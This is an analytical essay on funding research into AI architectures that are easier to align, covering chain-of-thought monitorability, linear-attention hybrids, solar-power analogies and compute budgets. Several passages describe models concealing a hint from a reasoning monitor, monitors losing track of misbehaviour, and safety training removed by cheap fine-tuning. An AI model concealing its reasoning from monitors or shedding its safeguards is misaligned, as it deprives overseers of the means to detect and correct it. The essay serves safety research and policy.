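If a model reasons in numbers, researchers might be able to read them. A common tool is a probe, a small program trained to detect a particular piece of information in a model's internal state. Fatima's *When Depth Adds Nothing* tested probes on a tiny looped model whose input sometimes contained a clue that let it earn its reward improperly. The probes scored perfectly after every pass through the loop. But control probes that saw only the input, or the model before its reinforcement learning, also scored perfectly. The probes could therefore have been detecting the clue itself rather than anything about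 how the model reasoned.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that hidden reasoning is "not necessarily less monitorable" and that the result depends on the task and the monitor. The researchers translated hidden reasoning into words and trained monitors on the translations. On mathematics, these monitors matched ones that read ordinary written reasoning. On question answering, they didn't, and they also did worse there on unfamiliar material. Reading internal states may therefore replace some of what a chain of thought provides, but developers can't yet rely on it.

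### Evidence from looped models in 2026

The issue became urgent in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used a looped design in GPT-6 Astra. According to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, The Information described the design as similar to Huginn's. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) that Pachocki didn't deny using loops. If the depth is that limited, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning.

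Raschka, a machine-learning writer, argues that people have made too much of the change, because going through 22 layers twice is much like having 44 layers. That is a fair point about a model with a small, fixed number of passes, but a developer may be able to increase the number of passes in a looped model with little or no retraining, whereas adding layers to a finished transformer requires more training. Huginn, for example, was trained with an average of 32 passes and can use 64.

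Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested what happens when the number of passes increases. They gave ByteDance's Ouro models questions with a hint about the answer, and a monitor checked whether the written reasoning admitted relying on the hint. The score is:

Monitorability = share of correct answers that the monitor flags ÷ share of correct answers due to the hint

with a maximum of 100%. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with a hint and 20% without one. At least three-quarters of its correct answers are then due to the hint. If the monitor flags 60% of the correct answers, the score is 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 80%.

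When the researchers had told the model to conceal the hint, doubling the passes from the usual four to eight lowered the smaller Ouro model's score from 78% to 42% on logic questions, from 41% to 24% on science and from 54% to 44% on engineering. Scores on the other five kinds of task did not fall consistently. Neither shorter reasoning nor worse answers explained the pattern.

This is good evidence about the number of passes, because nothing else about the model changed. The evidence about looped designs in general is weaker, because the models compared also differed in their training data. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which goes through its layers twice, averaged 81% without any instruction to conceal, compared with 67–77% for six ordinary models. Together, the results suggest that using a couple of passes doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor, but that using many more might.

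Ordinary progress may also weaken monitoring. In April, *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) found that language models struggled with complex planning unless they wrote out their reasoning. Astra has since become much better at working without written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks a model can do this way may now be about ten times as long. It also reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from Astra's chain of thought.

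Nobody has shown that loops caused this decrease. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain a related change, Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought. A matched pair of models would help settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

### What researchers look for

Researchers who look for efficient designs will probably keep finding ones that reason without words, because writing every thought in English is slow. The award that appears to have paid for Huginn, for example, was meant to find more efficient designs, not safer ones. More public compute could therefore speed up the discovery of designs that are harder to oversee as well as ones that are easier to oversee, depending on what researchers measure and which projects the award rules favour.

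## How outside designs reach company models

Even a fair test showing that one design is easier to align will change little unless companies adopt that design. Companies do adopt some outside designs. Since 2025, several have built large language models around layers that started in small experiments by university researchers. These cases are documented well enough to show how long each step took, who paid and what the companies wanted.

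### A memory of fixed size

These layers replace attention, the part of a transformer that weighs all the earlier words. For every token, attention stores a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the content. A new token produces a query, and the model looks for keys that match it. The store grows with the text. Linear attention instead adds every pair to a single table S, whose size never changes:

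Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Here k is the key and v is the value. To look something up, the model multiplies the table by the query. But pairs start to overlap. If each key has 128 numbers, the table can hold at most 128 pairs without interference.

Mamba-2, the second version of Mamba, multiplies the old table by a number α between 0 and 1 at each step, so that old information fades. Gated DeltaNet also erases what the table holds under a key before writing something new there:

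Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves the table unchanged, and β sets how much of the old entry to replace. Suppose a text gives Anna's room number as 12 and later changes it to 15. Plain linear attention adds the two and returns 27. Mamba-2 with α = 0.5 halves every stored number, including other people's, then adds 15 and returns 21. Gated DeltaNet with α and β both set to 1 returns 15 and leaves unrelated entries unchanged.

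Companies usually build hybrids, which combine such layers with some full-attention layers for exact lookup, as *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes. If one layer in four keeps full attention, the growing part of the memory shrinks by about 75%.

### From Mamba to Nvidia's models

Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao of Princeton introduced Mamba in December 2023. Their largest model in *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) had 2.8 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 3,500 H100 GPU-hours by the formulas given earlier. It scored slightly higher on average than a Pythia transformer more than twice its size. Gu and Dao cautioned that their models were small and that the advantage might not hold at 7 billion parameters. The paper's acknowledgements list no funder or supplier of compute.

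Six months after the Mamba paper, Nvidia paid for a larger test. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared a transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid, each with about 8 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens. Each run takes about 120,000 GPU-hours, or 35 times as much computing as Mamba's largest run. Most of the team worked at Nvidia, and Gu and Dao, who created Mamba, were co-authors.

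The pure Mamba-2 model did well on many tasks, but after 1.1 trillion tokens it was 17 points behind the transformer on MMLU. With 3.5 trillion tokens the gap shrank to 1.4 points, so a shorter test would have been misleading. It still struggled to look up a number in a phone book. The academics had proposed a model without attention, but the design that succeeded in Nvidia's tests was a hybrid with four attention layers out of 56. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average, and Waleffe and colleagues predicted that it would generate text up to eight times as fast.

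Nvidia began combining Mamba-2 with attention in its own models in April 2025. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes hybrids with up to 56 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, in which about 8% of the layers use attention. Nvidia's stated purpose in building them was "to reduce inference cost for a given accuracy level". It again trained a matched 8-billion-parameter transformer for comparison. IBM's Granite 4.0 models of October 2025 also combine Mamba-2 with attention, and IBM promoted them largely for needing less memory.

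Nvidia has kept to this hybrid design. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) contrasts "expensive self-attention layers" with "cheaper Mamba-2 layers". *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the 550-billion-parameter model from June 2026 generates text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as fast as Kimi-K2.6, two large Chinese models, but only 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5, which is also a hybrid. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) continued the series in October.

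### From Gated DeltaNet to Qwen

Gated DeltaNet moved even faster. Its lead developer, Songlin Yang, was an MIT student who did the work during an internship at Nvidia, so it came only partly from outside industry. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) compared ten designs, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. One such run takes about 540 GPU-hours, or under three weeks on a typical academic's four A100s. All ten would use just over half of a 10,000 GPU-hour award.

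In one test, the models had to find a number hidden in about 4,000 tokens of essays. Gated DeltaNet succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 56% for Mamba-2 and 19% for the older DeltaNet, which can't let information fade. On more realistic lookup tasks, Gated DeltaNet averaged 31%, the transformer 37%, and the best hybrid 40%.

Nine months later, in September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. NVIDIA's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking* lists the Gated DeltaNet paper among the model's references. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* says the aim was to make training and use more efficient for long texts and large models. The model has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token, and Qwen says it was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By these figures, training it took about 350 times the compute of one of Yang's runs.

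Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, writes that Qwen3-Next did worse than the earlier Qwen3 32B, which was trained on more than twice as much text. The older model also uses about ten times as many parameters per token, so the comparison puts the new architecture at a disadvantage. Alibaba still kept roughly the same three-to-one mixture in the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, as Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* reports. Qwen also uses this mixture in a 27-billion-parameter model.

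The table shows the largest run at each step, counting only the parameters in use. Nvidia trained its own models partly with 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster, so their real GPU-hours would be lower.

| Step | Date | H100 GPU-hours | Who paid | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | December 2023 | 3,500 | Not stated | Speed on long texts |
| Nvidia's matched comparison | June 2024 | 120,000 | Nvidia | Speed without loss of accuracy |
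| Nemotron-H | April 2025 | up to 4.7 million | Nvidia | Cheaper to run |
| Gated DeltaNet | December 2024 | 540 | Probably Nvidia, which hosted the work | Better recall at similar speed |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 190,000 | Alibaba | Efficiency with long texts |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 4.6 million | Nvidia | Speed for AI agents |

A public programme could easily have paid for the small experiments, and its largest awards could have covered Nvidia's comparison. But Nvidia had a commercial reason to run that comparison itself. Both designs could also be added to an existing transformer one layer at a time, which made switching easier.

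### MiniMax changes its mind

The Chinese company MiniMax adopted linear attention early and then dropped it. MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, mixed full attention with Lightning Attention, a linear form in which old information fades at a fixed rate. In October 2025 the company released M2, a 230-billion-parameter model with full attention in every layer.

Haohai Sun, the head of pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Sun wrote that small hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks everybody used at the time, but that at larger scale the hybrid was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. The team devised a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but nobody knew whether the test would still predict real performance in a bigger model. Sun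 also warned that a result from one month's mix of training data might reverse with the next month's.

Software was another obstacle. Linear attention often leaves a chip idle while it loads data, and it loses accuracy more easily when a company stores the model's numbers in a compressed format. Companies also save money by storing the model's work on the opening of a conversation and reusing it, but their software for this works better with ordinary attention.

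MiniMax also tested sliding windows, in which most layers look back only over a limited stretch of recent text. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the sliding-window version matched full attention on MMLU, with 85.6 against 85.5, and that both scored 99 at picking out the most common words in a text of 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the sliding-window version scored 72 and full attention scored 90, so a group that tested only shorter texts would have missed the problem.

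This was a hard test for sliding windows, however, because MiniMax converted a model it had already trained with full attention. Sun thinks that some of the model's ways of looking things up form early in pretraining and are difficult to change later. Xiaomi reached a different conclusion a few months later, reporting in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) that sliding-window hybrids can match or beat full attention if each layer can also learn to attend to nothing. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) also sides with sliding windows, but the dispute is still open.

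Other developers took MiniMax's reversal seriously. Scholak, whose team was building hybrids, feared that the team might be about to waste a lot of compute on a dead end (*Trouble in LA LA Land*, 2025). Within days, though, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi Linear, a hybrid that needs up to 75% less memory for earlier text. MiniMax also kept trying to reduce the computation that attention needs. Its next model, M3, uses sparse attention, which keeps all the earlier tokens but consults only a selection of them. MiniMax says this cuts the computation per token to a twentieth of M2's when the text is a million tokens long. The company released M3's weights in June 2026, according to Modular's *Day Zero* (2026).

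### Cost, speed and quality

None of these companies presented its choice of architecture as a safety measure. Sun's criteria were quality, speed and price. Nvidia included safety in Nemotron 3 Ultra's reinforcement learning, but gave speed and memory as its reasons for using Mamba layers. The companies may have had other, unstated reasons, but the savings are enough to explain their choices.

The history of hybrids is therefore good evidence that companies will adopt an outside idea that saves them money, but almost no evidence about whether they will adopt one that makes their models safer and costs them money. It also comes from companies that publish their designs, so it can't show how far linear attention has spread among the most capable closed models.

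### The case against steering

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, doubts that anyone can steer AI development towards a fundamentally safer paradigm. He accepts that the most powerful future systems may not be simple extensions of today's. But he thinks that a deliberately chosen, quite different alternative would be very hard to make competitive, and that other ways of reducing the danger are more likely to work.

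Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another AI safety researcher, sees a general mistake here. When a technology causes harm but gives its users a large advantage, people set out to develop a substitute that does the same job without the harm and is only slightly less competitive. They could instead reduce the harm directly, add safeguards, or regulate or ban the technology. He thinks developing a substitute is a popular plan partly because it sounds good, and that its supporters overestimate how much influence governments or anyone else has over technology.

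His example of a successful substitute is the plastic billiard ball. People invented it partly out of concern for elephants, but it replaced ivory because it was far cheaper. Mamba layers fit this pattern well. If they had also turned out to be safer than attention, the world would have gained a safer design by luck.

A more modest version of the argument, raised in the same discussion, is that developing a safer substitute may sometimes work, but the same effort would usually do more good if it went into safeguards or regulation. Supporters of public compute have a harder time answering this version, because every GPU-hour used on a new architecture can't go to work on current ones. Geodesic's late addition of good examples, for instance, was a change to an ordinary transformer that took little compute.

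### The dispute about solar power

Gietelink Oldenziel considered solar power the best counterexample, since people developed it partly to help the environment. But he argued that it supplied only about 2% of the world's energy, and that nobody had shown how much of its progress came from public policy. When someone replied that renewables already supplied about 40% of the European Union's energy, he answered that this figure covered only electricity rather than all energy use, and only one region.

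He was right about the figures, but a low share can be misleading when it is growing fast. Solar panels produced about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and their output had roughly doubled in three years. Electricity makes up only about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar's share of the total was still in the low single digits. In the European Union, renewables of all kinds produced nearly half of the electricity.

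The evidence on public policy is against him. *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) attributes around 60% of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012, which was about 97%, to policies that enlarged the market. Germany and other countries paid well above the market price for solar electricity for years, and manufacturers responded by building larger factories and spending more on research. The 60% is a model estimate, because nobody can observe how the market would have grown without subsidies, but it would have to be very wrong for policy to have had only a small effect.

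Gietelink Oldenziel also claimed that using existing competitive technology, such as nuclear fission, or reducing the harm directly, as with geoengineering, has a far better record of solving problems. This is only half convincing for climate change, because nuclear power has replaced a lot of coal, but nobody has used geoengineering on a scale that would show whether it works.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

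Solar power shows that public money can turn an uncompetitive technology into a cheap one. There are three reasons to expect less from the same approach in AI.

A safer AI system may give worse answers or refuse to act as an agent, and customers would notice. Solar power didn't have this problem because electricity from solar panels and coal is identical at the socket, so buyers only had to compare prices and allow for cloudy days.

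Partial success also helps less with AI than with clean energy. Replacing 30% of coal power with solar prevents roughly 30% of the emissions from coal, but if a safer design takes 30% of the AI market, a model in the other 70% may still cause a catastrophe. The comparison works better for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice.

AI designs spread much faster than solar power, which took about six decades after the first practical silicon cell in 1954 to compete widely on price. But frontier training compute also grows quickly, about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would have grown about threefold in the nine months Gated DeltaNet took to reach a large company model, and eight or nine times in the 16 months Mamba took to reach Nemotron-H. Linear attention, introduced in 2020, took more than four years to reach MiniMax-Text-01, during which compute would have grown over a thousandfold.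 Companies wanted these designs, and would presumably take longer to adopt one they didn't want.

### Two replies to the sceptics

One reply is that a safer design could succeed in some markets without winning everywhere. A government could require it for systems that control power grids, or a hospital group could refuse to buy anything else. Developers could then profit from the safer design in those markets while improving it. Solar panels had early markets like these, in satellites and in remote places without power lines.

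How much protection this gives depends on the main source of danger. A rule for power grids would help if the main risk were a dangerous mistake by an AI running the grid, but much less if a model not subject to the rule could break in from outside. Buyers would also need alignment tests to check that the design is safer.

The other reply is that early investment can close an efficiency gap. Suppose a safer design needs three times as much compute as the standard one. If the efficiency of the standard design doubles every eight months, the average rate Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, it improves 2.8-fold a year. To catch up in two years, the safer design would have to improve about 4.9-fold a year. That is much faster, but better training data and faster chips usually help both designs, so the extra work would mostly concern features specific to the new one.

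A threefold gap would also put a company using the safer design only about five months behind a rival with the same budget. This is because the effective compute behind leading models grows about 14-fold a year, with efficiency improving 2.8-fold and training budgets growing fivefold. Five months is a lot to a company in a race, but a regulator might well think it an acceptable delay for a safer system. If the design were also three times as expensive to run, the company would still pay more for every answer, even with a head start in training.

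### When each side is right

The sceptics are probably right about any design that remains more expensive to run, gives customers less of what they want and has no rule or large buyer supporting it. They are also right if dangerous systems are only a year or two away. Even the popular hybrids took 9 to 16 months to get from a paper to a large company model, and a safety-motivated design would first have to go through matched alignment tests.

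Supporters have a better case when a safer design is only slightly worse than the standard one, mainly because it has been neglected. Early versions of linear attention were clearly worse than full attention, but within about five years researchers had improved it enough for companies to build flagship models around it. A safer design could follow the same path if it can be added to existing models one layer at a time, or if it changes only the training data or objective. Public compute could support the early stages, when the design still looks like a poor investment.

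Research alone may not close the rest of the gap. Policies that created customers drove most of the fall in solar costs, and a programme that only lends chips to researchers does not create customers.

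## What a programme built for this purpose would need

None of the American, British or European programmes described so far exists to find out which AI designs are easier to align. A government that wanted such a programme would have to decide how many designs to test, how far to develop each one, and what to require of researchers in return for computing power.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose a programme starts with forty designs and gives each one training run at 10²² FLOP. The eight most promising then get a run ten times as large, and the best two get 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, about twice what it took to train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

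| Stage | Designs | FLOP per run | GPU-hours per run | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 10²² | 7,000 | 280,000 |
| Second | 8 | 10²³ | 70,000 | 560,000 |
| Final | 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 million | 2.8 million |
| All stages | | | | 3.6 million |

This figure covers only successful runs of the new designs. Tripling it to allow for matched baselines, failed runs and everything else gives about 11 million GPU-hours, or roughly a quarter of what Isambard-AI supplies in a year.

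The factor of three leaves a reasonable margin. If all the designs in a stage train on the same text, they can share one baseline, so the programme needs three baseline runs instead of fifty. Those three add about 1.5 million GPU-hours. A full search for good settings takes up to 9,600 GPU-hours for each of the forty designs, which adds about 400,000 more. That leaves more than 5 million GPU-hours for failures, later training stages and alignment tests.

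The price depends on which chips the programme rents and at what rate. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers of specialist AI clouds were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At those rates, 11 million GPU-hours would cost between $30 million and $39 million. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed the GH200, the chip in Isambard-AI, at $2.29, which would lower the cost to $25 million. Newer chips may cost more for the same work. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, at $9.52 an hour in late November. If a B200 does the work of 2.2 H100s, the same research would cost about $48 million.

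Changing the plan matters more than changing the price. The costs below assume $2.74 per GPU-hour.

| Plan | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 11 million | $30 million |
| 80 designs in the first stage | 12 million | $32 million |
| Total of 4.5 times the successful runs, as for Apertus 1.5 | 16 million | $45 million |
| Four finalists | 19 million | $53 million |
| Chips reach 20% of peak speed, not 40% | 22 million | $59 million |
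| Two finalists at 10²⁵ FLOP each | 44 million | $121 million |
| Four finalists, 20% of peak speed and 4.5 times the successful runs | 58 million | $158 million |

Doubling the number of designs in the first stage adds less than a tenth to the cost, because the two finalists account for over three-quarters of the compute. A programme can therefore admit many unusual designs, as long as it is strict about which ones reach the final stage. Even the most pessimistic plan costs about half as much as Isambard-AI did, although it would occupy that machine for 16 months.

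Confirming a result near the frontier would take far more computing power. One run at 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours, which would cost $190 million to $250 million to rent. It would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about a year and a half, or all of JUPITER, the larger German machine, for four months. A matched baseline would double the GPU-hours, cost and time, and each run would still use only a tenth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

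Buying a machine for such a run would cost a government far more than renting one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that the cluster for a frontier training run typically costs about ten times as much as the run, which here would mean around $2 billion. So a single country can afford to explore many designs, but no national machine today can confirm the best one's results at frontier scale.

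That could change in Europe. The EU is inviting companies to build seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). With Blackwell-class chips, one gigafactory could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two weeks. But the €30 billion plan relies on private investors for two-thirds of the money, and only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened in July (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The companies that build the sites would also want to sell most of the computing time.

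### What researchers need besides GPU-hours

In May 2024, NSF brought AI researchers and supercomputing experts together in Virginia to discuss what a national resource should provide. *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) lists alternatives to the transformer among the important questions that most academics can't study, because fine-tuning or prompting an existing model won't answer them. The report also explains why many AI researchers avoid national machines even when computing time is free.

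Researchers can't count on getting time on public machines when they need it. AI conferences have fixed deadlines, and a group that owns a small cluster knows it will be available in the last week before one. Pretraining needs hundreds or thousands of GPUs at once, and some runs fail. In the illustrative budget, a final-stage run would take six weeks on a quarter of Isambard-AI. On 4,000 chips it would take two weeks and would also show whether the design trains reliably on a cluster of that size. A programme therefore needs a guaranteed share of a machine most of the time and nearly all of it occasionally.

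It also needs awards that last longer than a year. Each stage depends on the results of the one before, and six or twelve months is too short for all three. Gil and Jha suggest approving a research theme, or a laboratory for an extended period, instead of each project separately, because researchers doing exploratory work can't say in advance what they will find. But long awards leave less for newcomers and make it easier for a group to carry on with an idea that isn't working. A programme could approve the whole series for three years but decide after each stage which designs continue.

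The programme would also need permanent research engineers. On many campuses graduate students look after the group's cluster, replacing failed machines and upgrading software when they could be doing research. The later stages of the programme would suit students even less, because academic conferences reward many small, exploratory projects, while scaling somebody else's design up to 10²⁴ FLOP takes months and may produce a single negative result. Gil and Jha want proper career paths for research engineers. Twenty engineers at an assumed $250,000 a year each would cost $15 million over three years, half as much as the compute.

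The engineers would need freedom to change the software. Supercomputing centres usually offer a fixed set of programs and upgrade them slowly, which suits a climate model better than a new neural network that needs its own low-level code. The programme should probably keep to one kind of chip, since attempts to move a large model to a different kind often fail.

Preparing the training data would be a separate project. A 30-billion-parameter model in the final stage would train on about 11 trillion tokens, and every design in a comparison should be trained on the same tokens. Gil and Jha want shared datasets to record where each part came from and what its licence allows. For alignment tests, the programme would also have to control how much of the text is about AI, since Geodesic's experiment showed that this can strongly affect a model's choices.

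After pretraining, the programme has to teach each model to follow instructions, apply reinforcement learning and let outside groups examine the result. Most of those groups need only four to eight GPUs, but need interactive access without a queue. Fifty groups with eight GPUs each would use 3.5 million GPU-hours in a year, most of the budget left for such work. Sharing a few hosted copies of each model, as the National Deep Inference Fabric does, would greatly reduce that total.

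AI agents that carry out research could add even more demand for computing power. Gil and Jha recommend that NSF fund tools to automate AI research, and note that these tools will need additional computing resources. Suppose a programme has 500 agents, that eight H100s can run 50 of them, and that each agent starts one ten-GPU-hour experiment a day. Running the agents would take 700,000 GPU-hours a year, and their experiments would take 1.8 million. Over three years, the total would be 7.6 million GPU-hours, which would raise the 11 million GPU-hour budget by about 70%. Agents could save engineers a lot of time, but a programme that uses them will have to ration their experiments.

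### Ways to supply the compute

The quickest way to supply 11 million GPU-hours is to reserve part of a national machine, either a quarter of Isambard-AI for one year or about 8% of it for three. The government already owns the chips, so the main drawback would be less computing time for other users. At the current average of 43,000 GPU-hours per project, the programme would displace about 250 projects.

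Governments have already reserved computing time for particular purposes, as in the UK's *AIRR Compute Opportunity*. The NAIRR Pilot's first call favoured work on testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret and protecting them from attack. But officials can change such priorities from one call to the next, as the UK has done, so a reserved share would need protection for the full three years.

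Cloud credits are easier to hand out but usually too small. Granted AI, a grants directory, reports that past awards of credits and hardware access for safety research ranged from $5,000 to over $100,000 and were typically valid for six to twelve months. At the October transaction price, $100,000 buys about 36,000 GPU-hours, enough for five runs in the first stage. One final-stage run would cost $3.8 million. A government could buy cloud time in bulk, but donated credits let the cloud company decide what to give and when to stop. The European Commission launched a donation scheme in October, and The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Mistral among the first to make pledges. Donors must show support that goes beyond their direct commercial interests, but a company could meet that condition without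 ever supporting work on an alternative to the transformer.

Charities have more reason to pay for safety. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, lends out 256 A100s for free, with a support team. The centre's *Compute Cluster* says the chips are specifically for research on machine learning safety. The cluster is equivalent to about 80 H100s, so it could finish the forty first-stage runs in five months, but a single final-stage run would take two years. In September 2025 the centre was accepting new outside applications only from people with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, which suggests that demand exceeds supply. The projects the centre describes mostly study existing language models, for example by getting past their safeguards or detecting lies, so even a cluster devoted to safety doesn't necessarily test new designs.

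Universities can also buy their own machines. The University of Texas at Austin is expanding its AI centre to more than 1,000 GPUs, according to its *UT Doubles Size of One of World’s Most Powerful AI Computing Hubs*. These could supply nearly 9 million GPU-hours a year, which would cover most of the illustrative budget if the GPUs match the H100. But the university controls them and intends them for research in medicine, biology, computer vision and language.

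The most ambitious plan so far is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). They plan an open, non-profit laboratory to study new AI architectures, including models of the physical world. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of another outlet's story, puts its resources at over €1 billion and 100 million GPU-hours a year. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory is due to open in the second quarter of 2027.

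If the 100 million figure is right and the chips are comparable to H100s, the illustrative programme would use 11% of EFAI's computing time in its first year. A run at 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 70%, so EFAI could make runs of that size possible, but not yet runs as large as GPT-6 Astra's. Telecompaper describes EFAI's purpose as reducing reliance on American and Chinese providers. EFAI's chances of also finding safer designs will depend on whether anyone there is assigned to test for safety.

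For tests at full frontier scale, some people propose a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory that European countries share. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues at the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, proposes that the EU spend €30–35 billion over three years on a laboratory that would make trustworthy AI its main goal and pursue several research directions at once. The think tank's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips on at most five campuses. Each superchip contains two Blackwells, so the whole network would equal nearly 900,000 H100s, and it could train a model the size of GPT-6 Astra in about a month. The think tank's *Building CERN for AI* recommends setting up the laboratory as an EU joint undertaking, like EuroHPC, funded by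 the EU, member countries and companies.

The table compares these options. The annual totals assume that every chip runs all year.

| Source of compute | H100 GPU-hours | Cost | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Isambard-AI | 11 million a year | $30–39 million at rental prices | National research funder |
| A $100,000 cloud credit | 28,000–36,000 in total | $100,000 | Cloud company or whoever buys the credit |
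| Center for AI Safety cluster | 700,000 a year | About $2 million a year at rental prices | The charity and its funders |
| UT Austin | Nearly 9 million a year | About $24 million a year at rental prices | The university |
| EFAI, as planned | 100 million a year | Over €1 billion | Governments and private partners |
| CERN for AI, as proposed | Nearly 8 billion a year | €30–35 billion over three years | EU joint undertaking |

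Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, favours a CERN for AI, but says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a forum post, argues that realistic versions would do little for safety, and that versions that would help, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, are probably out of reach. The post instead recommends an international treaty with red lines, followed by an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy, on the grounds that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will.

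That objection applies much less to a $30 million programme. A treaty and a series of architecture tests hardly compete for money at that level, and negotiators would find it easier to ban a dangerous design if they could point to a workable alternative. At €30 billion, the two would compete for the same ministers' attention, and the post is probably right that the treaty should come first.

### The danger of speeding up AI

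A programme that finds a better way to train AI could help all AI developers, including those who care little about safety. The effective compute behind leading models is growing about 14-fold a year, so publishing a design that halves the compute needed for a given level of performance would bring more powerful AI forward by about three months. That may be acceptable if the design is much safer, but if nobody has tested its safety, the programme may have spent public money only to make dangerous systems arrive sooner.

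The more neglected a design is, the more responsible the programme would be for any acceleration it causes. Supporters could say that companies would have found the design anyway, but that would weaken their own case for public compute, which assumes that companies leave good designs untested.

A final-stage model would use one five-hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute, so the model itself is unlikely to do anything that existing systems can't. The greater risk is that a company could use the design and its training settings at a far larger scale. The programme can reduce this risk by choosing which designs to develop. If a design trains twice as efficiently as a transformer but does most of its reasoning where nobody can read it, the programme can drop it and give the compute to one that is no more efficient than a transformer but easier to check.

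Others can still pursue a design after researchers drop it. A promising result at 10²² FLOP may be enough to interest a company, which could easily repeat the run and then try a larger one. The programme therefore needs rules for what researchers must test and when they may publish.

### Award rules and what they cost

The programme could require alignment tests for every design that reaches the second stage. Running the eight designs and their shared baseline four times each, at the size Geodesic used, would take about 720,000 GPU-hours, or 7% of the budget. A separate team should run the tests, so that inventors don't evaluate their own designs.

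The loss of academic freedom is a bigger drawback. Researchers could no longer use these awards to study a design just because it is interesting. Tests written for transformers may also be unfair to other designs. For example, any model that reasons in numbers will score poorly with a monitor that reads written reasoning, even if researchers have another good way to check the model. Letting applicants propose an additional test would help. Gil and Jha recommend a looser condition, that researchers follow good practice on a list of concerns from safety and privacy to sustainability and fairness. This would give researchers much more freedom, but almost any project could meet the condition without measuring alignment.

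Of the programme's rules, requiring matched baselines has the smallest downside. It even makes research more open, because other groups can reuse a published baseline instead of reconstructing an older method from the paper that describes it, which Gil and Jha report is often difficult. But some designs have no natural match. A system that learns from a robot's sensors, or entirely from its own experience, can't train on the same text as a transformer. If the programme allowed no exceptions, it would exclude some of the most unusual ideas, which it is meant to support.

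The programme would need to publish in stages. Researchers would release alignment results and failed designs at once, but hold back training recipes and model weights until the safety tests were complete. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can retrain it to undo its safety training, and nobody can recall the copies. Researchers who used the Center for AI Safety's cluster spent a few hundred dollars retraining Meta's Llama 2, after which it refused fewer than 1% of harmful instructions.

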